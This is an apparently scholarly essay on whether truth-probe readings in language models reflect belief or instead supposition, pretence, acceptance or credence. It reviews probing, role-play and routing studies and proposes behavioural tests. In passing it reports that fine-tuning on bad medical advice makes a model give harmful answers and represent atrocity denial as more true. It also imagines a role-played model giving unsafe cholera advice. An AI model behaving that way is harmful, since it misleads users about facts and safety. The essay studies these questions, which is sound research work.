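A model that reads that a bridge failed its inspection and then routes a heavy lorry around it seems to believe that the bridge failed. But it could choose the same route if the report were part of an exercise for trainee engineers or a thriller, because the safe route there would also avoid the bridge. Its activations might also mark "the bridge passed" as false in all of these cases. In the exercise or the thriller, though, the model might only be supposing or pretending that the bridge had failed.

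### What the attitudes share

The philosopher David Velleman made the general point in an essay called "On the Aim of Belief". Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, set it out by dividing attitudes into two groups. Desires and wishes treat a content as something to bring about. Beliefs treat it as already true, but so do suppositions and imaginings. (Shah and Velleman call this shared feature "acceptance", a much broader use of the word than the one that fits Nadia's rule about rain.) Applied to language models, the argument goes like this:

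1. Believing, supposing and imagining that it is raining all involve representing it as true that it is raining.
2. A truth representation shows at most that the model represents a content as true.
3. So a truth representation is compatible with any of these attitudes. If it is a belief, something else about it must make it one.

Someone could reject the first step by saying that imagining something means regarding it as fictional, not as true. But that wouldn't help anyone using actual probes, because Ying and colleagues' probes for facts about the world also classified truths about Frodo as true.

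Belief might differ from supposition and pretence in what it makes someone do. On the view that O'Brien (2005) discusses in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, a state is a belief if it disposes a person to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if its content were true. This view would suit researchers, because steering tests what a state does. Velleman objects that imagining can motivate people in the same way. A seminar handout, *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), describes his example of a child who imagines that she is an elephant next to a pail of water. She wishes to drink, so she moves her arms, which she imagines are her trunk, towards a chair, which she imagines is the pail. One could explain this by her believing that elephants drink that way and wanting to behave like one, but Velleman thinks that this makes her "depressingly unchildlike", because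 she would never really enter into the game.

In the handout, a philosopher named Rosen objects that adults who imagine a bear on the table don't run away, although they don't want to be eaten. Velleman replies that they also believe there is no bear, and that this belief counteracts the imagining. But if the two states have the same effects on behaviour, it is hard to see why the belief should prevail over the imagining. Rosen's objection suggests that steering could help to separate belief from pretence if researchers put the two in conflict, which they don't do when they push one claim towards falsity and watch one answer change.

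Shah and Velleman look instead at how people form and revise the attitude. People adopt a supposition because it is useful in an argument and drop it when it stops being useful, whereas a belief responds to evidence. Like Hofweber and colleagues, Shah and Velleman make truth the standard of correctness for belief. They support this by observing that anyone who asks herself whether to believe that it is raining ends up asking whether it is raining. Finding out whether it is raining doesn't settle whether to *suppose* that it is. They don't require a belief to respond only to evidence, since wishful thinking also affects beliefs.

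Another of Rosen's examples suggests that responding to the facts isn't enough for belief either. A history teacher tells you to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. What you imagine depends on the facts, but imagining it isn't the same as believing it. Hofweber and colleagues' doubt about pretraining is similar, since a model's states may follow the facts only because its training text does.

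If Shah and Velleman are right, a probe reading from a single moment cannot identify a belief, because whether a state is a belief depends on what would make it change.

### A workspace for pretending

Psychologists face a similar problem with children. In an experiment by Alan Leslie, a child "fills" two toy cups with pretend juice. The experimenter turns one upside down, shakes it, puts it back and asks which cup is empty. Langland-Hassan reports in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief* that all ten two-year-olds pointed to the overturned cup, although both cups had been empty throughout. They had inferred what would follow from a real spill, without losing track of the real cups. *On the relation between pretense and belief* calls the first ability "mirroring" and the second "quarantining". A child who spills pretend tea expects the table to be wet only in the game.

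In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich explain both abilities by proposing that the mind has a separate workspace, the Possible World Box. Representations in the box can have the same content as beliefs. They are in the same "code" as beliefs, and the same inference mechanisms process both. The child then acts on a real desire to behave in a way that fits the description in the box. Langland-Hassan explains that the box is shorthand for how the mind handles a group of representations, and needn't be a place in the brain.

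If a language model worked like this, a marker for truth might well belong to the shared code. A probe would then give the same reading whether the model believed that a cup was full or was pretending that it was. Tests of inference would also give similar results, since the model would use the same mechanisms to draw conclusions in both cases. To tell belief from pretence, researchers would have to find out which box the content was in.

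Langland-Hassan thinks that there is no such box. On his account, imagining that a cup is full means judging what would probably happen if it were full, using ordinary beliefs about cups and liquids. Pretending means acting on those judgements. The child therefore has only beliefs and desires. She believes that the cup would now be empty if it had been full, not that it was ever full. If this account were applied to a model, the error would be about what the state represents, rather than about whether it is a belief. The state that a probe detects during a game might be a belief about what holds in the game.

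Chalmers similarly notes that even if researchers know that an AI model represents "Australians are unsuccessful", the content could be a goal, a belief, a credence or a supposition, "with very different results". Probes are hard to extend to other attitudes because, to label the training data, researchers would need to know which goals or suppositions the model already had. They could instruct the model to suppose something and label the resulting activations "supposition", but the label would describe the instruction, and the model might have believed the claim or ignored it instead.

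### When the prompt contradicts the facts

Schouten and colleagues tested whether a truth probe's reading changes when the prompt calls true facts incorrect. They gave Llama 2 7B, now an old model, school science questions such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The prompt gave relevant facts before the answer, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and labelled them either "correct" or, falsely, "incorrect". If the model relied on its own view of where New York is, the label should not change how it represents the answer.

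The label made a large difference. One of the probes, a difference-of-means probe trained on questions without any supporting facts, gave these average readings:

| Label on the supporting facts | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| "Incorrect" | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Calling the facts incorrect reduced the gap between right and wrong answers from 0.40 to 0.08. Schouten and colleagues also found no layer where a probe did better than chance but ignored the preceding statements, so they had no separate measure of what the model would treat as true regardless of the prompt. In another model, OLMo 7B, the instruction-tuned version had a stronger tendency to treat the prompt's statements as true, at least in its later layers.

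We would expect these readings if the model were supposing what the prompt states. But someone who trusted the prompt would also change her belief about the answer. Neither supposition nor belief explains why unrelated statements also moved this probe's readings, on average by about 80% as much as relevant ones.

Researchers could distinguish a supposition from a belief by tracking the reading after the supposition ends. One prompt could ask the model to suppose that New York is in the southern hemisphere, work out when its days are shortest, and then set the supposition aside. Another could present the same claim as a discovery from a source the model generally trusts. The readings might be identical while the model works on the question, but only a belief should remain afterwards.

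### A shared slot

A model also has to distinguish between claims that appear side by side. If a prompt says that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red, a capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what colour the cup is. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (July 2026) looked for the part of the computation that does this in models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They searched for a small set of directions in activation space along which copying activations from one prompt into another would change the answer.

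They found two such sets, at different places in the prompt. One, which they call the value slot, is at the word for the colour. Copying it from a prompt about another colour changed the model's answer to that colour. Directions found using questions about Anna's belief worked 87% to 95% as well on questions about the real cup, so the slot doesn't separate what Anna believes from what is true.

The other set, the router, is at the end of the question. Suppose the model is about to answer "red", and the researchers copy in the router from a prompt in which Ben believes that a box is green. The model then answers "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be. If the router carried a colour, the model would answer "green". The answer switched in this way every time, and the model never gave the other prompt's colour. When Steele and colleagues removed the router's directions from an ordinary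 run of OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about Anna's belief fell from 95.6% to zero, which is good evidence that the model normally uses those directions.

The companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), extends the idea to paintings, dreams, films, the past and hypothetical situations. The researchers trained a router on one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", and applied it to the others. They measured its success as follows:

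transfer index = (success in the new context − success of random directions) ÷ (success in the original context − success of random directions)

If the router succeeded 100% of the time in its original context and 83% in a new one, and random directions succeeded 37% of the time, the index would be (83 − 37) ÷ (100 − 37), or 0.73. The index averaged 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71 for three models of about 3 billion weights each, and belief didn't stand out from the other contexts.

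This looks much like Nichols and Stich's picture, in which contents share one code but the system handles them differently. But the beliefs here are Anna's, and "reality" is only what the prompt presents as real, so there is no actual cup for the model to have a view about. The model could be supposing the whole passage, including the part about reality. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of these states is a belief.

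The experiments also limit what the general argument shows. Although the value slot didn't separate belief from reality, an ordinary probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy which clause the word came from. So activations can carry information about whether a claim is something someone believes or a fact of the story. A truth probe may miss this information only because nobody trained it to detect it.

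A model may also use different representations to report a fact and to reason from it. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule for sorting objects by colour, with blue and green going to Anna and red and brown to Ben. Changing the activations along one set of directions always changed the colour the model reported but never who got the object. Changing them along another set always changed who got the object, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clear in a second model. If larger models work the same way, researchers who find the state behind a model's answer may not have found the one it reasons with, and only the second might behave like a belief.

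### Playing Darwin

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests pretence more directly. In this June 2026 study, Sturgeon, Africa and Black had models play 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each persona, they collected claims now known to be false, some that the persona would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and some that the persona would have rejected. Both kinds are false and cover similar topics, so a difference between them should come from the persona.

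They tried five ways of changing what a model says:

- a prompt describing the character and the limits of its knowledge;
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the name;
- fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice;
- Open Character Training, a longer process that starts from a written account of the character's outlook and includes training on self-descriptions;
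- fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

The last involves no historical persona and serves as a comparison. Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time with the prompt alone, and 98.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning. So if its truth representations didn't change, that wasn't because it failed to take on the role.

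To compare readings, the researchers rescaled each probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The *lift* is the rescaled score after the change minus the score before it. They also tested behaviour, using methods adapted from Slocum and colleagues' work on implanted facts. They put a false claim in the model's mouth and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

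| Training | Probe lift | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model would talk about the aether as Darwin might, but claims the persona would have believed scored an average of 0.43 based on the model's activations, compared with 0.86 for claims that were true and already accepted in the persona's time. The model also gave up most of the persona's claims after one mild challenge, but defended true claims from the same period 64.9% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that this kind of role-play is shallow, while emergent misalignment changes what the model represents as true.

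The figures in the last row cover different sets of claims. The lift of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The lift for ordinary factual falsehoods was only 0.01. The 56% covers 390 statements of 13 kinds, and these models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including the ordinary ones. A general tendency not to back down probably explains some of that, but it can't explain all of it, because the model defended false statements more often than true ones (56% against 35%).

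### Why prompting still moves the scores

Prompting had little effect on whether false claims looked true, yet it reliably separated the two kinds of false claim. The reason is that a persona prompt lowered the probe's readings for everything, and lowered some less than others. These are the changes in raw scores, before any rescaling, at one of the layers the researchers studied:

| Kind of claim | Change under the persona prompt |
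|---|---|
| Simple facts accepted in any era | −2.38 |
| False, and the persona would have rejected it | −1.88 |
| True, and the persona would have accepted it | −1.61 |
| False, but the persona would have believed it | −0.91 |

The gap between the two kinds of false claim is −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97. This relative shift is large, but none of the scores moved towards truth. The general fall in scores may have little to do with belief, since a prompt's format can shift all of a probe's scores at once.

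On Llama, part of the gap doesn't depend on the right persona. In the experiments with biographical questions and answers, the character's own biography produced a gap of 0.88, facts from other characters' lives produced 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia-style facts produced 0.33. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the right biography produced a gap.

A probe that tracked how likely or how coherent a statement was would also show such a gap, because a claim about the aether is less surprising after a page about Victorian science. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track these properties instead of belief. They also found that a separate probe could tell what a persona would have believed from what it would have rejected with 95.2% accuracy, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. So the truth probe isn't simply detecting what Darwin would say. The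 truth probe could still respond to likelihood in general, and training on harmful text might make atrocity denial seem more likely too.

### Ending the game

The challenge test separates pretence from belief less well than readers might infer from the percentages. The real Darwin wouldn't have abandoned a settled view because someone mentioned unnamed experts, and a good actor playing him wouldn't either. The fine-tuned models often withdrew a claim while staying in character, which shows poor acting as well as weak belief. For the same reason, the 62.3% after Open Character Training could come from a deeper belief or a better performance.

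Probe readings are better at revealing pretence than at ruling it out. If a model asserts something while its activations still mark it as false, that is some evidence of pretence, whoever the speaker is. A high reading is harder to interpret, because pretending may sometimes change a model's truth representations and sometimes leave them as they were. Lampinen and colleagues, for example, took the reversed readings in their chakra conversation as a sign of role-play.

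Open Character Training is the hardest case. It raised the scores of false claims from the persona's time, but unlike prompting and ordinary persona fine-tuning, it also lowered the scores of modern truths that the persona's contemporaries rejected. It made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often, too. This looks like the start of a change in outlook, but the lower scores for modern truths appeared only when the researchers trained a new probe on the altered model. The models also kept their persona prompts during the tests, so the researchers didn't see how they behaved without those prompts.

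We could test that by removing the prompt and asking for practical help. Suppose a model trained to play a Victorian doctor defends the theory that bad air causes cholera. A user with no interest in role-play then asks how to protect a family during an outbreak. If the model recommends clean water, it was using the theory only as part of the role, just as Nadia pretends there is a storm in her nephew's game but leaves the real windows open. If it recommends airing the bedrooms and doesn't mention water, pretence no longer explains its advice.

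## Could the state be an acceptance?

The advice to air the bedrooms may not come from belief, even if it isn't pretence. A doctor can prescribe a treatment because the guidelines require it, while privately doubting that it works. Her patients really take the medicine, so she isn't pretending. She accepts that the treatment works, much as Nadia accepts that it is raining when her firm's rule requires her to.

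### Taking something for granted

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that people act both on their beliefs and on what they take for granted in a particular context for practical reasons. In one of his examples, which Paglieri quotes in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, someone is planning a building project, but his subcontractors can only give a range of costs. To be safe, he assumes that every bill will come in at the top of its range. Suppose he has $80,000 and three subcontractors each quote between $20,000 and $30,000. He plans for $90,000, so he decides to split the project in two. But if someone offered him a bet on the total, with the closest guess winning, he might well say $75,000.

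In another of Bratman's examples, a close friend is accused of a terrible crime, and the evidence is strong. Out of loyalty, you might take his innocence for granted when you plan a dinner party, but you shouldn't if you are on the jury. Belief isn't supposed to vary like this. As Soter notes in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays, but not on Thursdays, that Mercury is the planet closest to the sun. Bratman also denies that acceptance is mere supposition or pretence. The builder actually splits the project, rather than just working out what would follow if costs were high.

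L. Jonathan Cohen (1992), in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, emphasizes choice. For Cohen, believing something is being disposed to feel that it is true when the question comes up, which nobody can choose to feel. Accepting it is having a policy of using it as a premise, whatever one feels. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, builds on this by listing what a believer tends to do: say yes when asked, feel that it is so, believe what follows from it, reason from it, be surprised if it turns out false, and act accordingly. Someone who merely accepts a claim tends to do all of these except feel that it is so, and she accepts what follows from it instead of believing it.

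Nobody knows whether a language model feels anything when it processes a sentence, so if a feeling is the main difference between belief and acceptance, experiments may never find that difference. Bratman's contrasts are more useful here. An acceptance can change with the context and with what is at stake, while a belief should change with the evidence.

Acceptance still depends partly on evidence. Alston imagines the captain of an American football defence who accepts that the other side will run up the middle, because that seems the most likely play, and lines up his players to stop it. He isn't sure he's right, but he couldn't simply have accepted that the quarterback would run the opposite way.

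Other philosophers use "acceptance" differently. For Bas van Fraassen, accepting a scientific theory means believing that it is right about everything observable and committing oneself to working within it. Robert Stalnaker counts belief as one kind of acceptance, along with supposing and presuming, so in his usage it would make little sense to ask whether a state is a belief or an acceptance.

Paglieri doubts that Bratman's examples involve a separate attitude. The builder believes that the highest costs are unlikely but possible, and he badly wants to avoid running out of money. That is enough to explain his caution. Even if Paglieri is right, an observer who saw only the plan could easily conclude that the builder expected to pay $90,000.

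### An objection to the four standards

Friedman and Duede (2026) object in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that an accepted premise could do well on all of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use). Friedman and Duede say that philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by varying the context, the evidence and the practical stakes, and that a probe trained on labelled sentences is too coarse to do the same.

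The objection may be even stronger for coherence. Dellsén, in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, argues that strict logic governs a kind of acceptance rather than belief. Suppose a person believes whatever she is more than 90% confident of. If she is 94% confident of each of two unrelated claims, her confidence that both are true is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88%. She then believes each claim but not the two together, which seems reasonable. But if she takes both claims as given in order to explain something, she must also accept them together, because she needs to be able to combine them in her explanation. If Dellsén is right, a model whose states obeyed logic perfectly would look more like an accepter than a believer. Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence, but that hardly counts in favour of belief, since a poor probe would produce the same result.

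Defenders of the belief view can give a better reply by appealing to the probes' accuracy. In many probing experiments, researchers give the model a sentence such as "Paris is in France" with no assigned role or instructions about what to assume. Nothing is at stake, yet the probe still classifies the sentence as true. In Bratman's theory, as Soter explains it, beliefs are the default background to a person's reasoning, and she needs a reason to depart from them. If the model has no such reason, the state that guides its answers is probably part of that default background.

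This counts against an acceptance limited to one task, but less strongly against a general policy. Soter describes a parent who believes his child is lying about something serious but decides to take her word for it in every part of their life together. Fine-tuning might give a model a similarly broad policy of treating the contents of reference works as true, because human raters reward the resulting answers. The model would follow this policy without being instructed to, and its answers would mostly be accurate because reference works mostly are. Researchers could partly test this by probing the model before it is trained on human ratings.

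A more demanding version of the use standard would also help. Herrmann and Levinstein already require a model to use the state "in a role appropriate for belief", but they say that comprehensive tests of this don't exist yet. We could spell out that role by requiring the state to guide the model by default wherever its content matters, to change when the evidence changes, and to stay the same when only the consequences of a mistake change. The builder's assumption about costs would fail this standard, because he would drop it if he had plenty of money.

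That answers the objection about definitions, but Friedman and Duede are still right about method. Steering a model once and watching its answer change can't show whether the state meets the stricter standard, because the answer should also change if the state is only an accepted premise. Researchers have to compare what the state does in different situations.

### Behaviour first

Friedman and Duede propose that researchers study what models do before looking inside them. They call this "ecologically sensitive behavioral analysis". They treat the conversation as the model's environment. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation is still available to it. The tests should also be severe enough that a model without the ability or trait being tested would almost certainly fail.

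They take the idea from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues made a similar case in 2017 with weakly electric fish. These fish sense objects through an electric field, and when two meet, each adjusts its field to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists had mapped this response in detail using signals that covered the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow, local ones. When they tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, a probe trained on isolated sentences might miss something if a model handles a premise it is using for a task differently from a plain statement.

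This approach limits the conclusions researchers can draw, because a result from one kind of conversation may not hold in another. Friedman and Duede welcome this as proper caution. They also say that researchers can answer many practical questions about models without deciding whether models have mental states. That may be true of safety testing, but it doesn't answer the question about belief.

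Behaviour might not settle that question even in principle. Soter thinks that accepting something against one's beliefs takes continuous work, because the belief is still there. The person has to notice each point where it would affect her thinking, block it, and reason from the accepted premise instead. When she is tired or distracted, she may slip back. But someone who never slipped could reason and act exactly as a believer would, differing only in how her mind produced the behaviour. With a language model, researchers can at least look for that difference. If a model accepts a claim in Soter's way, its activations should contain a contrary belief that has little effect on its output.

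### Acting as though certain

Belief and acceptance are easy to confuse in practice. Friedman and Duede discuss a 2025 study in which Geng and colleagues measured a model's beliefs by its stated beliefs and its choice of actions. For example, they asked a model whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then had it choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. The model next debated the subject, faced attempts at persuasion, or read about it. Both its answers and its choices often shifted afterwards.

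Friedman and Duede point out that we can describe this result without mentioning belief. Caution is reasonable because a model that has just argued for one side may go on using that side's premises for the rest of the conversation. Its answer and its choice of cutlery would then change together, as they would if it had changed its mind. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to ask again in a setting where the debate no longer gave the model a reason to take a side.

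A researcher could go further and *define* belief as acting as though one were certain. This definition has the advantage of applying to any system that makes choices, and it requires no theory of activations or feelings. It also picks out something that matters for safety, because if a model acts as though a bridge is sound, lorries will cross it whether the model believes the bridge is sound or only accepts that it is.

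But this definition of belief is close to Stalnaker's description of acceptance, which is "to act, in certain respects, as if one believed it". It would count the builder as believing that every bill will be as high as possible, although he would bet against it, and it would count someone who checks a ladder she already believes is stable as not believing that it is. The definition also can't distinguish a model whose beliefs have changed from one that is following instructions. A developer could fix the model that is following instructions by editing the prompt, but might have to retrain the one whose beliefs have changed.

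### Counsel for the defence

Soter's example of acceptance is a lawyer who believes that her client is guilty but accepts in court that he is innocent. Suppose a user tells a model to act as defence counsel for a man accused of taking $5,000 from his employer's safe. The model asks who else knew the combination, suggests checking his colleagues' alibis, and drafts a speech saying that the real thief is still free. It treats the client's innocence as a premise and draws sensible conclusions from it about safes, alibis and motives. If the man is innocent, the premise is also accurate. Now suppose that his next employer gives the model the same case file in a separate conversation and asks whether to give him the combination to a safe. If the model says no, it probably accepted his innocence for the defence without ever believing it.

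A proposed test could make this comparison more systematic by varying the evidence and the stakes separately. The evidence against the client is either weak (he was in the building) or strong (a camera filmed him opening the safe and taking the money). The penalty is either a small fine or ten years in prison. To keep the penalty from serving as a clue to his guilt, the prompts say that the same theft carries different sentences in different places. The model isn't told to treat him as innocent. It has to decide whether to contest the charge or to admit it and ask for leniency, and it writes private planning notes before it does. These are the premises we would expect in the notes:

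| Evidence against him | Penalty | If the model plans from its beliefs | If it accepts what the case requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Fine | Innocent | Innocent |
| Weak | Ten years | Innocent | Innocent |
| Strong | Fine | Guilty | Guilty |
| Strong | Ten years | Guilty | Innocent |

The last row matters most, because only there does the model have both good evidence of guilt and a strong practical reason to set it aside. In all four cases, the researchers also offer the model a bet. A sealed recording will show who took the money, and the model scores a point for guessing correctly, with no effect on the trial. Finally, they probe the model's activations for the sentence "The client took the money", at the same place in every prompt. With strong evidence and a long sentence, the results could look like this:

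| What the model is doing | Notes | Bet | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning from a belief that he is guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Accepting his innocence, while the probe detects its belief | Innocent | Guilty | Guilty |
| Accepting his innocence, while the probe detects the accepted premise | Innocent | Guilty | Innocent |
| Believing that he is innocent, against the evidence | Innocent | Innocent | Innocent |

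The second and third rows describe models that behave identically, so we need the probe to tell them apart. In the second, the truth representation depends on the evidence, as a belief should, while the plan depends on the stakes. In the third, the truth representation is an acceptance, so researchers who had called it a belief would be wrong.

A prompt that mentions prison might lower all of a probe's readings, so the researchers should compare changes rather than single scores. Suppose that raising the penalty from a fine to ten years in prison lowers the reading for "The client took the money" from 0.9 to 0.3 when the evidence is strong, and from 0.2 to 0.1 when it is weak. The general effect of mentioning prison is then about 0.1, and the remaining 0.5 of the first drop would suggest acceptance.

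Paglieri would explain the second row differently. On his account, the model has no separate attitude of acceptance, only a belief that the client is guilty and a goal of keeping him out of prison. The test can't rule this out, but on either explanation the probe has found a belief. Some philosophers also think that the moral stakes affect how much confidence a justified belief requires. On their view, the prospect of a long prison sentence could give the model a reason to stop believing that the client is guilty. But it wouldn't give the model a reason to believe that he is innocent, and the model should still bet according to the evidence.

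A model can't collect its winnings, but Smolin and Wilder's experiments give some reason to trust the bet. They varied both the evidence and the payoffs, and capable models mostly answered as though the payoffs didn't affect their view of the facts. But their equation gave each question its own starting point, which could hide a shift that was the same in every case. The prompts also gave models no reason to take the patient's health for granted, as a lawyer has reason to do with her client's innocence.

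## Is the state a belief or a credence?

The test with the stolen money uses the model's bet to measure what it believes about its client, but a bet shows only which outcome the bettor thinks is more likely. Nadia would bet against any single ticket in a big lottery, yet she might say she doesn't believe it will lose, only that it almost certainly will. A state could respond to evidence, stay the same when the stakes change, and guide every bet, yet still be a credence rather than a belief.

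### High confidence without belief

Buchak explains in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* that a belief rules out the possibility that its content is false, whereas a credence below 1 leaves that possibility open. Suppose Nadia believes that the crew will finish on Friday, while her sister has a credence of 0.98 that it will. If the crew doesn't finish by then, Nadia was wrong, but her sister can reply that she never took a stand and had allowed for a delay.

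The Lockean thesis, named after the philosopher John Locke, makes the difference one of degree. To believe a claim is to have a credence in it at or above some threshold *t*, which is less than 1. Take a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, and set *t* at 0.99:

| Claim | Credence | Believed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 will lose | 0.999 | Yes |
| Tickets 1 to 10 will all lose | 0.990 | Yes |
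| Tickets 1 to 11 will all lose | 0.989 | No |
| All 1,000 tickets will lose | 0 | No |
| One of the tickets will win | 1 | Yes |

The first row applies to every ticket, so together with the last row it produces the conflict that Leitgeb's stability condition is meant to prevent. If a rational person should believe the conjunction of everything she believes, she should believe a contradiction. Raising the threshold to some higher value *t* doesn't help, because the problem returns in any lottery with more than 1/(1 − *t*) tickets (100 for a threshold of 0.99, and 10,000 for 0.9999).

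Lockeans usually reply by rejecting the rule about conjunctions, because small risks of error add up. If a probe classified each of 1,000 claims as true and their conjunction as false, the model would fail a strict test of logical consistency, but a Lockean would consider this combination a sensible way to allow for mistakes.

Buchak's objection to the thesis doesn't need the rule about conjunctions. You leave a seminar room and return to find your phone gone. Only Jake and Barbara were there. Consider two kinds of evidence:

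| Evidence | Credence that Jake took it | Should you believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Men steal phones ten times as often as women | 0.91 | No |
| Men and women steal equally often, but a witness who is right 90% of the time says she saw Jake take it | 0.90 | Yes |

With only the statistics, you should bet that Jake did it, but he could fairly protest that you have no evidence about him in particular. No credence threshold for belief gives the right answer in both rows, because your credence is higher in the row where you lack the belief. Buchak suggests that the difference is causal, since the witness's report depends on what Jake did and Jake's being a man doesn't.

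Leitgeb defends a version of the Lockean thesis that requires the confidence to be stable. Buchak tests a version of this idea with two bus accidents. In the first, your credence that a certain company's bus was involved is 0.8, because the company runs 80% of the buses of the relevant colour. In the second, it is 0.75, because a witness who is right 75% of the time named the company. If a new witness, also 75% reliable, then names the rival company, the credences fall to 0.57 and 0.50. The statistical credence is slightly more stable, although you believed the company's bus was involved only in the second case.

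A Lockean could answer that you do believe Jake took the phone but don't have the right to accuse him. Buchak thinks belief and the right to blame go together, because blaming someone requires believing that they did it, and a high credence isn't enough. Her argument is also about what a rational person should believe. A careless person or a model might believe he took it on the statistics alone.

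### Taking a claim for granted

If belief isn't high credence, it needs some other role. *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder 2011) argues that believing something involves an automatic disposition to treat it as true in reasoning. Its example is Renzo, who has to return a DVD. An express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. Another train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of missing his stop, which would mean a $5 fine. The second train therefore costs $4.50 on average, so he takes the express.

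Renzo ignored a 1 in 10,000 chance that the scanner would reject his ticket and he would have to buy another. Had he included it, the average costs would have been $3.0003 and $4.5002, and he would still have taken the express. Ignoring the chance means treating it as true that his ticket will work, while including it means treating that as very probable. Because he takes the express either way, an observer who saw only his choice couldn't tell which he had done.

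People need the shortcut because they can't consider every remote possibility. But the disposition has to give way when a mistake would be disastrous. Suppose Sarah has heard that the sandwich on the right contains almond butter. She will hand it to a friend without hesitation, but she won't give it to a nephew with a severe peanut allergy.

The opposing view explains Sarah's case using credence alone. On an account that Brian Weatherson, Dorit Ganson, and Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath have defended in different versions, to believe something is to be confident enough to act as if it were true, and the confidence required depends on the situation. Sarah is equally confident in both cases, but not confident enough when the nephew's safety is at stake. Ross and Schroeder object that someone could be confident enough to act as if a claim were true and still never take it for granted, like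 Renzo in his second calculation. Weatherson has since changed position, and in *Knowledge* (2024) he calls it a mistake to have identified beliefs from the outputs of deliberation instead of its inputs. Wimmer (2021), by contrast, denies that belief requires a disposition to reason from what one believes.

Some philosophers would drop belief altogether and explain action with credences and the values people put on outcomes, which Chalmers mentions as a possibly more scientific approach. A neural network computes with numbers throughout, so this approach may seem to suit it. But a model also has limited computation for each token, so it may need shortcuts like Renzo's.

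### Four numbers for one sentence

Researchers who want to know a model's credence have several numbers to choose from. Take the sentence "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*", which is true, and some invented values:

| Number | What it is | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's output | A score that a separate classifier computes from the model's activations | 0.97 |
| Next-token probability | The model's probability for "Yes" after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" | 0.62 |
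| Stated confidence | What the model writes when someone asks how confident it is | 90% |
| Credence | The degree of confidence that guides the model's reasoning and choices, if it has one | 0.75 |

All four measurements could be accurate. Perhaps 97% of the probe's training sentences with similar activations were true. The model may give "Yes" a low probability because it divides its probability among several ways of agreeing, and it may write "90%" because people who discuss films tend to sound sure. Yet it might pay no more than 75 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Fincher directed the film, and no instrument measures that price directly.

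The probe's output is the easiest to mistake for a credence, especially if the probe is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the sentences to which it gives 0.8 are true. But calibration is measured against the labels on a particular set of sentences, so a calibrated probe's output depends on how many of them are true. Suppose a certain pattern of activation is four times as common among true sentences as among false ones. If half the sentences in the set are true, then four out of five sentences with the pattern are true, and a calibrated probe gives it 0.8. If only a fifth are true, then half the sentences with the pattern are true, and a calibrated probe gives it 0.5. The model and the activation are the same in both cases, so the difference in output can't reflect a change in the model's confidence.

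*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) notes that models can be confidently wrong on questions built around popular misconceptions. A probe that accurately gives those wrong answers a low probability of being true is not measuring the model's confidence in them. Accordingly, although Dies and colleagues treat their probe's "true" as belief, they call its calibrated probabilities estimates of support for a claim rather than direct observations of the model's credences.

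### Keeling and Street's three claims

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine what researchers mean when they call a model 75% confident, and whether they are justified in saying so.

They first argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally. These attributions can't just be shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world as well as in which word comes next. Many researchers also hope to train models to report their confidence honestly, not just to produce useful numbers, and they warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. This warning makes sense only if the model might have confidence of its own that differs from what it reports.

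Their second claim is that models may well have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. A credence, as they use the term, is a real mental state of the kind people have, which helps to cause behaviour, so a number that merely summarises a pattern of choices doesn't count as one. They think the most promising argument is that credences would explain certain abilities, such as finding a way through a simulated building and then describing it, but statistical patterns in language might explain these too. Probes give some evidence that models have attitudes of some kind. However, a probe could also predict truth from a model's desires, if the model happened to desire what was true, and even a belief-like state needn't come in degrees.

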